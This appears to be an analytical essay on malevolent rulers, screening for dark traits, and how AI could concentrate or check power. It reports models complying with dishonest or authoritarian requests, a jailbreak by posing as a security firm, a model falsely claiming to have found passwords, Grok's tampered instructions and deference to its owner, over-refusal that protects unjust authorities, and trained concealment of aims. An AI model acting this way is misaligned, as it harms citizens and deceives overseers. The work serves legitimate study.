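A ruler's character matters only if a different ruler would have acted differently. This is hard to test because events also determine who rules. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* explains that recessions hurt American presidents' chances of re-election, and that coups are less likely when the economy is growing. So a country that does badly under a new leader may have been in trouble before that leader took power.

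Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident. Such deaths happen at more or less random times, so a lasting change in economic growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Jones and Olken found such changes, which were largest in autocracies where the leader faced few constraints.

In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) report that Jones and Olken's results imply that leaders' effects on annual growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. A leader who raised growth by that much would leave the economy about 16% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. But when Easterly and Pennings tried to measure the contribution of each leader since 1950, they found few contributions that they could reliably distinguish from zero. It is therefore hard to judge a particular leader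 from economic growth under them, even though leaders matter in general.

This supports one part of the malicious-actor argument, since an AI workforce that removed the remaining constraints on a ruler would probably make who rules matter even more. But growth is a poor measure of oppression, and Jones and Olken did not measure leaders' personalities. Althaus and Baumann cite a study that did, and it found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. But there have been fewer than fifty American presidents, and all of them were constrained by a legislature and courts.

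### Seeking power, winning it and being changed by it

If callous people are unusually common among rulers, there are three likely explanations, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | What researchers should find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Callous people seek power more | Candidates are more callous than people who never apply | Screen candidates, or recruit people who did not apply |
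| Selection favours callous people | Winners are more callous than losing candidates | Change how voters and organisations choose |
| Power makes people callous | Leaders become more callous in office | Limit how much power anyone has, and for how long |

Althaus and Baumann cite several studies linking dark traits to a desire for power, but people who want power don't always get it. In the PsyPost article *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows*, Craig Neumann, a psychologist at the University of North Texas, says that people with malevolent traits do not get ahead, despite their tendency to cheat and manipulate. Neumann's study found that such traits were more common among citizens of less democratic countries. He thinks where people live can influence their personality, so a callous population might be partly a result of bad government as well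 as a cause of it.

There is some evidence that selection favours callous people. Nai (2019) found that election candidates with higher psychopathy ratings tended to win more votes. The difference between men and women in Landay and colleagues' results also fits this explanation, if those who decide promotions forgive ruthlessness in men but not in women. Selection for callousness is probably stronger in unstable countries, where anyone reluctant to betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann observe that choosing rulers by lottery or royal birth would at least produce rulers no more malevolent than the general population.

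The best experimental evidence is for the third explanation. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, point out that studies of real leaders can't easily separate the effect of power from the tendency of corrupt people to seek it. So they appointed the leaders in their experiment and gave some more power than others. The leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers. They could take extra for themselves, but every 5 units they gained this way cost their followers 6.

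In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more corruptly when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. The second experiment, with 240 participants, measured leaders' behaviour over time. Participants gave their views on how a responsible leader should divide the money, so the leaders knew when they were breaking a norm that people like themselves had endorsed. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but this did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

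Bendahan and colleagues explain their prediction with a simple model. A leader gains *l* from each extra unit taken, and suffers a psychological cost *c* for each unit beyond what the group considers fair. The leader will break the norm if

*l* > *c*,

and *c* falls as power rises. Suppose *l* is 5. Someone with a *c* of 7 would respect the norm, but if power lowered their *c* to 4, they would start to break it. A callous person might have a *c* of 2 before gaining any power at all. In this model, corruption brings ordinary people to the point where callous people start.

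Mead and colleagues (2018) proposed that narcissism links power to corruption, and that gaining power makes people feel more entitled, especially people with high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that their study linked higher testosterone to entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. If Mead and colleagues are right, holding power may partly cause the dark traits that researchers measure in serving leaders.

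Taking too much money in a laboratory game is very different from subjugating a country, and nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing with power. But the experiments are relevant to *b*, the chance that a person who isn't callous would choose to dominate others. If power changes people, their behavior before they had it is a poor guide to *b*, which is probably higher than their friends would guess.

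The three explanations can all be true at once. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test people before they compete for power and again years after some of them have won. Nai and Toros's raters judged each candidate just after an election, so the results fit any of the three.

### Fanatics

Many people who took part in the worst atrocities believed they were doing good. Althaus discusses such people in a later essay, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. It defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of a doctrine, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. The essay argues that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule in the Congo, which it attributes mainly to greed, and the First World War.

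By the essay's count, fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and non-fanatical actors for 16%. The count covers intentional mass killing and excludes accidental famines. The essay describes many of its classifications as uncertain.

Many fanatics would die for their cause, whereas malevolent people are usually selfish. Even a perfectly accurate test for dark traits would therefore miss a kind, self-sacrificing person who believed that God or history required a massacre. But the essay also says that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have strong dark traits, while many of their followers are ordinary people looking for meaning. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are therefore evidence that both fanaticism and dark traits are dangerous, but three cases are too few to show which mattered more.

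In their earlier essay, Althaus and Baumann argue that a leader's character matters by comparing leaders with similar beliefs. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. The comparison is useful, but both men governed after Stalin's terror, when other party leaders had good reason to fear another ruler like him. Hitler set out his racial theories and his support for violence in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, years before he took power, so holding office did not give him those aims.

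It isn't always clear who counts as a fanatic. In the online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist pointed to the killing of 500,000 to 1 million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting liberal democracy as a universal good. The reply was that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame, and that the Americans had betrayed liberal principles. Another commenter objected that Marxists excuse communist crimes the same way. If killing for a cause makes a government fanatical, the finding that fanatics did most of the killing is partly true by definition.

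The essay also includes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever. These same respondents also chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the share was 19% to 25%. *David Althaus's Shortform*, an earlier note, suggests that this wish to punish may be even more worrying than sadism.

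Answering a questionnaire has no consequences, and most of these people would probably hesitate if they had the power to do it. But if even a tenth of them meant what they said, *b* would be higher than the 1% in the optimistic version of the risk calculation.

### The people who escape study

Psychologists can miss callous people who have good self-control, because doctors usually diagnose psychopathy or a similar disorder after someone has committed a crime or had a serious personal crisis. Callous people with good self-control have no reason to see a therapist and may never break the law. *Reimagining malevolence*, an essay on the EA Forum, adds that very violent people often end up in prison or dead, so they may do less harm in the long run than less impulsive psychopaths.

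Common tests have the same bias. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, one of the most widely used, has 20 items in two groups. One group covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Someone who is cruel and manipulative but patient would score lower overall than someone who has every trait on the list. Althaus and Baumann think the patient person is probably more dangerous.

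Such a person may also be good at seeming selfless. Many dictators successfully presented themselves as visionaries who worked tirelessly for others, and even experienced politicians misjudged them. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Truman also expected Stalin to keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that some of these remarks may have been diplomacy.

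If the most capable psychopaths lie on questionnaires, the true link may be stronger than the weak one Landay and colleagues found. But if every weak result were treated as proof of how well psychopaths hide, no evidence could count against the theory. It is better to ask the people around a leader as well. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* introduces a short questionnaire that managers can complete about themselves and colleagues about them. It measures boldness separately from meanness and lack of restraint. If many successful managers described themselves as kind while their staff described them as mean, that would be evidence of concealment.

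### Tests that are hard to cheat

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop "manipulation-proof" measures of malevolence. Organisations could use these to screen heads of government, chief executives, the first upload candidates and the people whose feedback shapes powerful AI systems.

One option is to interview former friends and colleagues. Landay also recommends this for managers, and told Medical Xpress (2018) that promotions should not depend only on quarterly figures. *When it's not safe to be me* notes that employees with more psychopathic supervisors report more distress and emotional exhaustion, so interviewers could learn a lot from them. But people often leave an abusive manager for another job without reporting the abuse (Medical Xpress, 2018), which means interviewers would need to find former staff as well as current ones. A skilled manipulator may also have charmed or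 bribed the witnesses.

Background checks rely less on what people say about a candidate. Intelligence agencies already run them, and Althaus and Baumann suggest that private investigators could run them for other important posts. A record of broken promises and ruined colleagues is hard to erase, but a clean record is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a patient person may have behaved well for years while they had little to gain from behaving badly.

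If brain measures worked, they would be harder to fake. A scanner might show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, when they see another person in pain. Researchers would first need examples to train such a test on, and the obvious ones are diagnosed psychopaths, who differ most from the careful, successful psychopaths the test would need to catch. Brain studies also often use too few people to produce reliable results. Cost is less of an obstacle, since a leading AI company could easily afford an MRI scanner, which costs up to about $3 million.

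With uploads, testers could also put copies through the staged situations that Shulman describes and reset them afterwards. However, Althaus and Baumann warn that competition might later favour ruthless uploads even if none of the first ones were malevolent.

A test for callousness works only if somebody can reject the candidate. A board can refuse to appoint a chief executive, and a laboratory can choose a different volunteer for uploading. But a founder who already controls an AI company, or a president who already commands the army, can decline to take the test.

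Althaus and Baumann's most controversial suggestion is that if parents start to use genetic enhancement, they should avoid embryos with an extremely high genetic risk of dark traits. Althaus and Baumann do not recommend genetic enhancement itself. They warn that a government could use the same technology to breed out rebelliousness, and they think it is too early to campaign publicly for the idea. Any children selected this way would also take decades to reach positions of power, which is too late to help if AGI arrives within the next several years.

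### The base rate problem

Even a very good test would wrongly accuse many people, because strongly malevolent people are rare. Suppose 1% of candidates are malevolent. The test correctly flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). These are invented figures, and no existing test is known to do this well on people who are trying to cheat. Among 10,000 candidates, the results would be:

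| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malevolent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not malevolent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people flagged, or about 15%, are malevolent, so it would be unjust to treat a positive result as proof. A second test with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would flag 81 of the 90 malevolent people and about 25 of the 495 others, so about 77% of those flagged twice would be malevolent. But the mistakes may not be independent, since someone who can charm an interviewer may also have charmed their old colleagues.

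The test looks much better to an employer. Only 10 of the 9,415 people it clears are malevolent, or about 0.1%, so choosing someone from that group reduces the risk nearly tenfold. An upload project with thousands of volunteers could reject all 585 people the test flags and still have plenty left. Rejecting someone would be a much bigger loss in an election with two serious candidates.

This benefit is much smaller if the most dangerous people are good at passing the test. If it catches only 30% of malevolent people, 70 of the 9,475 people it clears are malevolent, so the chance of selecting a malevolent person falls only from 1% to about 0.7%.

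Screening also doesn't reduce the risk from people who aren't callous. If, as before, 80% of callous controllers and 20% of others would choose to dominate, the more accurate test reduces the chance of domination only from 20.6% to 20.1%. If only 1% of others would, it reduces the chance from about 1.8% to 1.1%, which is a large improvement for a single test. But Bendahan and colleagues' experiments are a reason to doubt that so few others would choose to dominate.

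### Objections to screening people

One objection is that testing for malevolence punishes people for traits they did not choose, even if they have never harmed anyone. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers and universities already select people partly for innate traits such as intelligence. They also compare the test to a top-secret security clearance, which can involve interviews with former spouses, a review of psychiatric records and a polygraph. Nobody would accept such scrutiny for a routine job, but people do when the stakes are high enough. This defence is reasonable for a handful of extraordinary posts, but it would not justify testing every manager. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that their idea might encourage personality testing in general.

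Althaus and Baumann also answer the possible objection that tests are unnecessary because everyone could see what Hitler was like. They say that many people suspected it, but it was not common knowledge. Supporters could dismiss an accusation as slander, and accusers risked reprisals. A trusted public test result would have let people know that others knew too, which might have made it easier for them to act together, much as officers in a coup act on what they expect other officers to do.

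Some voters might know that a candidate is malevolent and not care. Althaus and Baumann raise the "frightening possibility" that some people want a moderately malevolent leader, perhaps because they expect that leader to be ruthless on their behalf. Companies and parties may also want such leaders, since dark traits can help a leader negotiate and win public approval.

The most dangerous misuse of screening would be for a government to brand its opponents as psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann raise this risk themselves. They hope a reliable test would serve as an objective arbiter of good intentions, but it wouldn't remove the risk, because the examiner may still find it easy to cheat even if candidates can't, and a ruler who controls the clinic can choose the result. A false result is also more useful when the public trusts the test. Screening therefore needs examiners who are independent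 of the people in power, whereas limits on what any office-holder can do don't require anyone to judge character.

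## Experiments on AI systems and the record of their use

An AI workforce that refused illegal orders would limit rulers regardless of their character. Researchers can already test whether models refuse such orders, and can give people the same orders for comparison. But developers replace their models every few months, so the results may not hold for later models.

### Paying people and machines to cheat

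*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments on people who could earn money by lying. In the basic task, a participant rolls a die ten times in private and receives one cent for every point they report.

In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported their own die rolls and the rest had a machine do it. One group of those using the machine wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Another chose whether the machine would learn from honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest example reports. A third set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

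| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through example reports | about 50% |
| Through the dial | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically to the delegators in the first. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as liars, and a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

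This matters for *b*, the chance that a controller who isn't callous would choose to dominate others. The participants were ordinary people, and most of those with a dial asked for at least some cheating. A ruler with AI officials could similarly ask for calm streets or a good election result and never hear how the officials achieved it. The comparison is loose, since the lies were worth a few cents and some participants may have felt that a dial marked "profit" gave them permission. But the experiment suggests how a person without dark traits might order things they would not do themselves.

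The third study compared human and machine helpers. In it, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and they asked for about as much cheating from people as from machines. Another 975 people received these instructions as helpers and earned more if they followed them. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. The human helpers were much more likely to refuse and report honestly. They often refused even instructions written for a machine, so the wording did not explain the difference.

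In the fourth study, participants had to declare income they had earned, and a 35% tax on it went to the Red Cross. Models carried out about 60% of the fully dishonest instructions in this task, where cheating took money from a charity, compared with about 95% in the dice task. People carried out roughly 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks.

In the earlier model of refusal, a plotter who needs five people, each with a 40% chance of agreeing, has about a 1% chance of getting all five. A single machine doing the work of all five would comply at least 60% of the time. Applying these numbers to a massacre would be a mistake, because developers train AI models much harder against helping with violence than against lying about dice rolls, and people who refuse to cheat for small sums have sometimes killed for a cause. The AI models in the experiments are also at least two years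 old.

Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages: a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting the die is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, particularly at the end of the user's instructions, but it would do little to stop a ruler, because the ruler writes those instructions. GPT-4, the oldest model tested, was the easiest to restrain.

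### Asking for help to take power

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tests the use of AI to gain power more directly than experiments on cheating at dice do. It examines how 24 American and Chinese models respond to people who want more power. Some requests would give the user power at nobody's expense, and others would take power away from somebody without benefiting the user. In a "power grab", the user would gain power by taking it from someone else. Control requests shifted no power but were likely to make a cautious model refuse for other reasons.

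| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| User gains power, nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Somebody loses power, user gains none | 14.5% |
| User takes power from somebody | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs most often and harmless gains least often. Refusals of power grabs also rose with the number of people who stood to lose, from 13.8% when the target was one individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The control requests showed no such trend. Some models refused almost nothing, while others refused about a third of the requests.

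Martorell and colleagues deliberately left out illegal or harmful means, and much of ordinary politics consists of taking power from someone who has it. An opposition party that wants help with its campaign is attempting a power grab in this sense. The 59% figure therefore does not mean that models assist with 59% of attempts to subjugate a society. The rise with scale is more informative than the rates, because it suggests that models respond to something about the concentration of power even when nobody mentions a crime.

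Each request in the test was also a single message, so the results don't show what a persistent user could obtain. The models answered without reasoning first, and in a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made them refuse less. A user who was already dominant met only slightly more resistance than a newcomer, and the difference was detectable only when all the power-shifting requests were combined. That is a little worrying, since the people best placed to take over a country already have a lot of power.

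In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall tested more blatant requests in *The Dictatorship Eval*. He gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on historical methods of authoritarian rule, at six levels of disguise. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the direct requests and Gemini resisted most of them, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. For example, GPT-5.4 declined to build a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers, and Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while looking like modernisation.

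At the hardest level, the models received a routine programming task inside software with an authoritarian purpose, and nearly all of them complied nearly all of the time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database. Claude Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to suspected critics of a company, but in another case it refused to improve code for targeting dissidents. The purpose was not well hidden in any of this software.

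An AI system's refusal to help with an openly stated plan for dictatorship is a weak safeguard in an automated government, because most work would reach the system as small technical tasks. Human clerks have also served terrible governments by doing small tasks without asking what they were for. But a clerk may eventually learn what the office does and talk about it at home, while a model that fixes a bug may never be given any information about the rest of the system.

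Hall is not sure that models should refuse all such work. A request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" might come from a secret police force or from a city council that wants more people at its meetings. If models refused whenever they were suspicious, private companies would in effect be overruling elected governments. As a compromise, Hall proposes that models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that laws and contracts should determine how they respond.

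Anthropic has since added a similar measure to its own safety tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 simulated sessions in which another AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour. One score covers help with coups, election tampering, political surveillance and the "autogolpe", in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. Overall, the model cooperated with misuse much less than comparable earlier models. But it occasionally gave substantial help with extreme requests, including some for autonomous weapons, without the user needing an elaborate trick.

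In his newsletter, Free Systems, Hall says that Anthropic also uses his scenarios to train its models. He welcomes this but wants researchers to write new scenarios and keep them secret, because a model trained on a test may do well on it without becoming more resistant in general.

A later Anthropic *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the new model was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This could matter a great deal in a coup, because a plotter with an official title would claim to be acting lawfully, and an AI system often has no independent way to check.

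### When refusal protects the ruler

An AI system that respects rules can also protect whoever makes them. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were absurd, deeply unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. According to the researchers' summary of the same name from Philosophy of Computing, they put 1,290 queries to 18 models, with cases ranging from petty church rules to persecution by a state. The models overwhelmingly refused to help, and often suggested using official channels or confronting the authority openly, which is sensible advice in a dispute with a landlord but could get someone killed in a dictatorship.

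The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, asked ten commercial models to write material criticising various leaders and governments. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Board reports that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse when the target was repressive. It attributes this to the models reproducing the laws and customs of countries that restrict speech, whether or not anyone designed them to.

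These results make it less likely that citizens could use their own AI to resist a ruler's, as some had hoped, at least with the models companies now sell. A government can order a special version with fewer limits, but a dissident usually has to use the public one. If the public version won't help with either a coup or unlawful resistance to one, that favours whoever already controls the state.

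### Winning people over

A would-be ruler who still needs human supporters could use AI to persuade them. AI is already very good at this when people know that someone is trying to change their minds. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

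Secret persuasion appears to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against a user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted it by 21 points.

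This makes Amodei's concern that AI companies could manipulate their millions of users seem less urgent, at least if the manipulation has to stay hidden. A one-point shift could decide a very close vote, but it would not make people accept a dictator. The experiment covered only one policy, though, and a ruler who also controlled the newspapers might do better. Open persuasion is stronger, but everyone can see it happening and opponents can reply.

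*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models with material from more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. Most models helped produce propaganda at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the original claim more harmful, while others complied but toned it down. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, measured whether models would try to talk someone into clearly harmful things such as joining a terrorist group. By the time of the test, GPT and Claude models almost never did, but Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly any persuasion the testers asked for.

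AI can run an influence campaign as well as write material for one. Anthropic put models on simulated social media platforms, with account bans and other obstacles like those on real ones, and told them to spend several weeks discouraging people from voting for a candidate or inflaming divisions within a country. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored 29.5 out of 32 on the first task and 28.5 on the second, compared with about 24 on each for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive evidence of danger, because the scores were near the maximum and the "voters" were AI models. That caution is reasonable, given how little covert persuasion changed real people's minds.

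### Who writes a model's rules

The same card reports that the version of Mythos 5.1 with ordinary training responded harmlessly to all but about 0.3% of 300 harmful requests about elections, and behaved appropriately in 90% of longer adversarial conversations. The two versions differ mainly in how their developer trained them.

In January 2026, Anthropic released the constitution it uses to train its general-access Claude models. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. One absolute rule forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize an extreme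 and illegitimate degree of control over society.

This is an attempt to restore, in software, the risk of refusal that rulers have always faced. But under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine legitimate human oversight during the present period of AI development, because a model's own values may be faulty. Claude may refuse to take part in something, but it should not resist retraining or shutdown. This is a sensible precaution against AI takeover, but a model trained this way would probably stay out of a constitutional crisis. In Davidson's example of a coup with 10% of the robots, staying out could let a small loyal force win.

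OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI reorganised it around five values, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and human agency is another of the five. OpenAI also sets firm boundaries that users can't change. Martorell and colleagues cite OpenAI's position that its models should not erode participation in civic life. Neither company's document would protect anyone if the people in charge of training chose to ignore it.

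They would not need a new technique for this. Developers already make "helpful-only" models, like the one in the influence test, to measure what a model can do without its refusals. Hall concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's limits. Small experiments have also shown that developers can train a model to conceal some of its aims. Published rules are still useful, because employees and auditors can compare a model's behaviour with them, and an executive who secretly wants an exception has to hide it from more people.

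The clearest public examples of someone interfering with a model's political answers come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In February 2025, users discovered that its chatbot, Grok, had standing instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company said someone had altered the instructions without authorisation, and promised to publish them and monitor the system around the clock.

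In July, after xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. Days later, the programmer Simon Willison showed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said that nobody had told the model to do this. It explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had built it, so it looked for what the company or its owner had said.

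In the February and May cases, a few lines of text changed what a chatbot told a very large audience. Both changes were crude and users caught them quickly, which suggests that only a more careful change would last. The search for Musk's views suggests that a model may start to defer to its owner simply because it has information about who the owner is, even if nobody plotted this or secretly trained it to do so. But repeating an owner's opinions is much less serious than obeying an illegal order from him, and nobody has shown that the first leads to the second.

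### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the American government openly disagreed about who should set limits on the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. Hall quotes Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth calling Anthropic's position an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages or prevents defence suppliers from using its products.

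Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that a supplier able to influence its models after selling them is a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

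Each side has a serious argument about concentrated power. Amodei fears that the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, among others, could free a handful of officials from the usual checks. But a private company that can decide what an army's systems will do has a power nobody elected it to hold. The government's security argument also resembles the worry about secret loyalties, since a supplier that can change a model to protect citizens could change it for other reasons.

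Neither side in the dispute has to be malicious. The limits on military AI will depend on the law and the officials who interpret it if the government wins completely, and on the values of a few executives if companies do. Those executives may change their minds or sell to a different government. A contract that a court could enforce against both sides would leave neither in sole control, but the government rejected the terms Anthropic proposed.

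Governments have also begun to decide who may use the strongest models. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its public release because there was a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and that it had also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These limits had a plausible security reason, but a head of state who wanted exclusive access for worse reasons could use the same powers and give the same explanation.

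### What governments and criminals have done with AI

The longest record of AI in political repression comes from China. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined an app that police in the Xinjiang region used to collect information on residents. The app was connected to a larger system that flagged people for investigation, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Officers still visited people's homes and detained them, but the software determined whom they visited.

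Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. This is some of the best evidence that AI can already weaken protest as a check on rulers. Because China was authoritarian long before it had the technology, the evidence is more about keeping power than about taking it.

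AI companies publish reports on customers they have caught misusing their models. In 2025, OpenAI described people, apparently in China, who had used ChatGPT to work on code and sales material for a tool to monitor protests in the West. The tool seemed to run on Meta's freely downloadable Llama. Later that year, OpenAI banned accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal to track the movements of Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority that the Xinjiang system targets.

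In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences.

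These reports show that governments want AI for surveillance and espionage and will try to get it from companies that forbid such uses. They don't describe anyone seizing a state with AI, and there is no documented case anywhere. They also contain no information about the personalities of the people involved, so an official who drafts a surveillance proposal may be a sadist or may be doing what the department was set up to do.

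The record also has gaps. A company sees only what happens on its own systems, so it learns little about how a government uses a model it has downloaded and runs privately. The company also has little reason to publicise misuse by its own executives or its largest government customers, whom *AI-enabled coups* considers the most dangerous. Attempts by outsiders are therefore much better documented than attempts by insiders would be.

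### How exclusive the best AI is

A model's refusals matter less if a plotter can switch to another model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found that in early December 2026 the leading model that anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models that companies sell access to. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found a gap about twice as large in hacking and computer security.

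Anyone with a downloadable model's files and enough computing power can retrain it to refuse less, and some downloadable models may need no retraining. *The Alignment Tax*, on the blog Live in the Future, reports that in a later round of Hall's test on 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none. If those figures are right, a government whose requests the best models refuse could use a somewhat weaker model instead.

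The same small gap also protects people, because a company's rivals and a government's opponents can get AI nearly as good as the leader's. But the published estimates leave out the stronger models that companies have not yet released.

If a company used a new model internally for a hypothetical three months before releasing it, its staff would be about six months ahead of anyone relying on downloadable models, and nine or ten months ahead in security work.

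Access can also be unequal when everyone uses the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but the public gets Fable, which has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has fewer of these safeguards. A company therefore decides who gets which abilities, though there are good reasons to keep help with biological weapons from the public. *AI-enabled coups* warns that exclusive access could make the other two dangers worse, for example by helping a head of state work out where to place loyal AI in the military.

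A good model is also more useful to an organisation that can run many copies of it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). That is about 880,000 hours of work. If an agent does as much in an hour as a person does, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need nearly 490 years to do the same work.

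OpenAI could assemble this workforce without recruiting anyone and disband it the same week. A small group with a downloadable model could not do the same unless it also had the computers to run thousands of agents. The run is better evidence of how large a workforce one company can direct than of what such a workforce could do in politics, where Davidson expects AI to become skilled later than in mathematics.

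## Whether such rule would last, and how bad it would be

Most past tyrannies eventually ended or softened, so anyone who argues that a future one would be permanent has to explain why the causes would stop working. The economist Bryan Caplan took up this question in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He writes that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. In a summary on the economics site Econlib (2005), he says the best thing about the main ones is that they did not last very long. Still, in a 2008 Econlib post, he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, though he admitted the figure involved guesswork.

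### What ended earlier tyrannies

| Cause | Example | What AGI or uploading could change |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives after Mao died | An uploaded ruler would not age |
| Defection by the elite | Mussolini's own party council voted against him in 1943 | Obedient AI could replace the elite |
| Revolt | Ceaușescu fell in 1989 once the army stopped defending him from the crowds | AI soldiers might not change sides |
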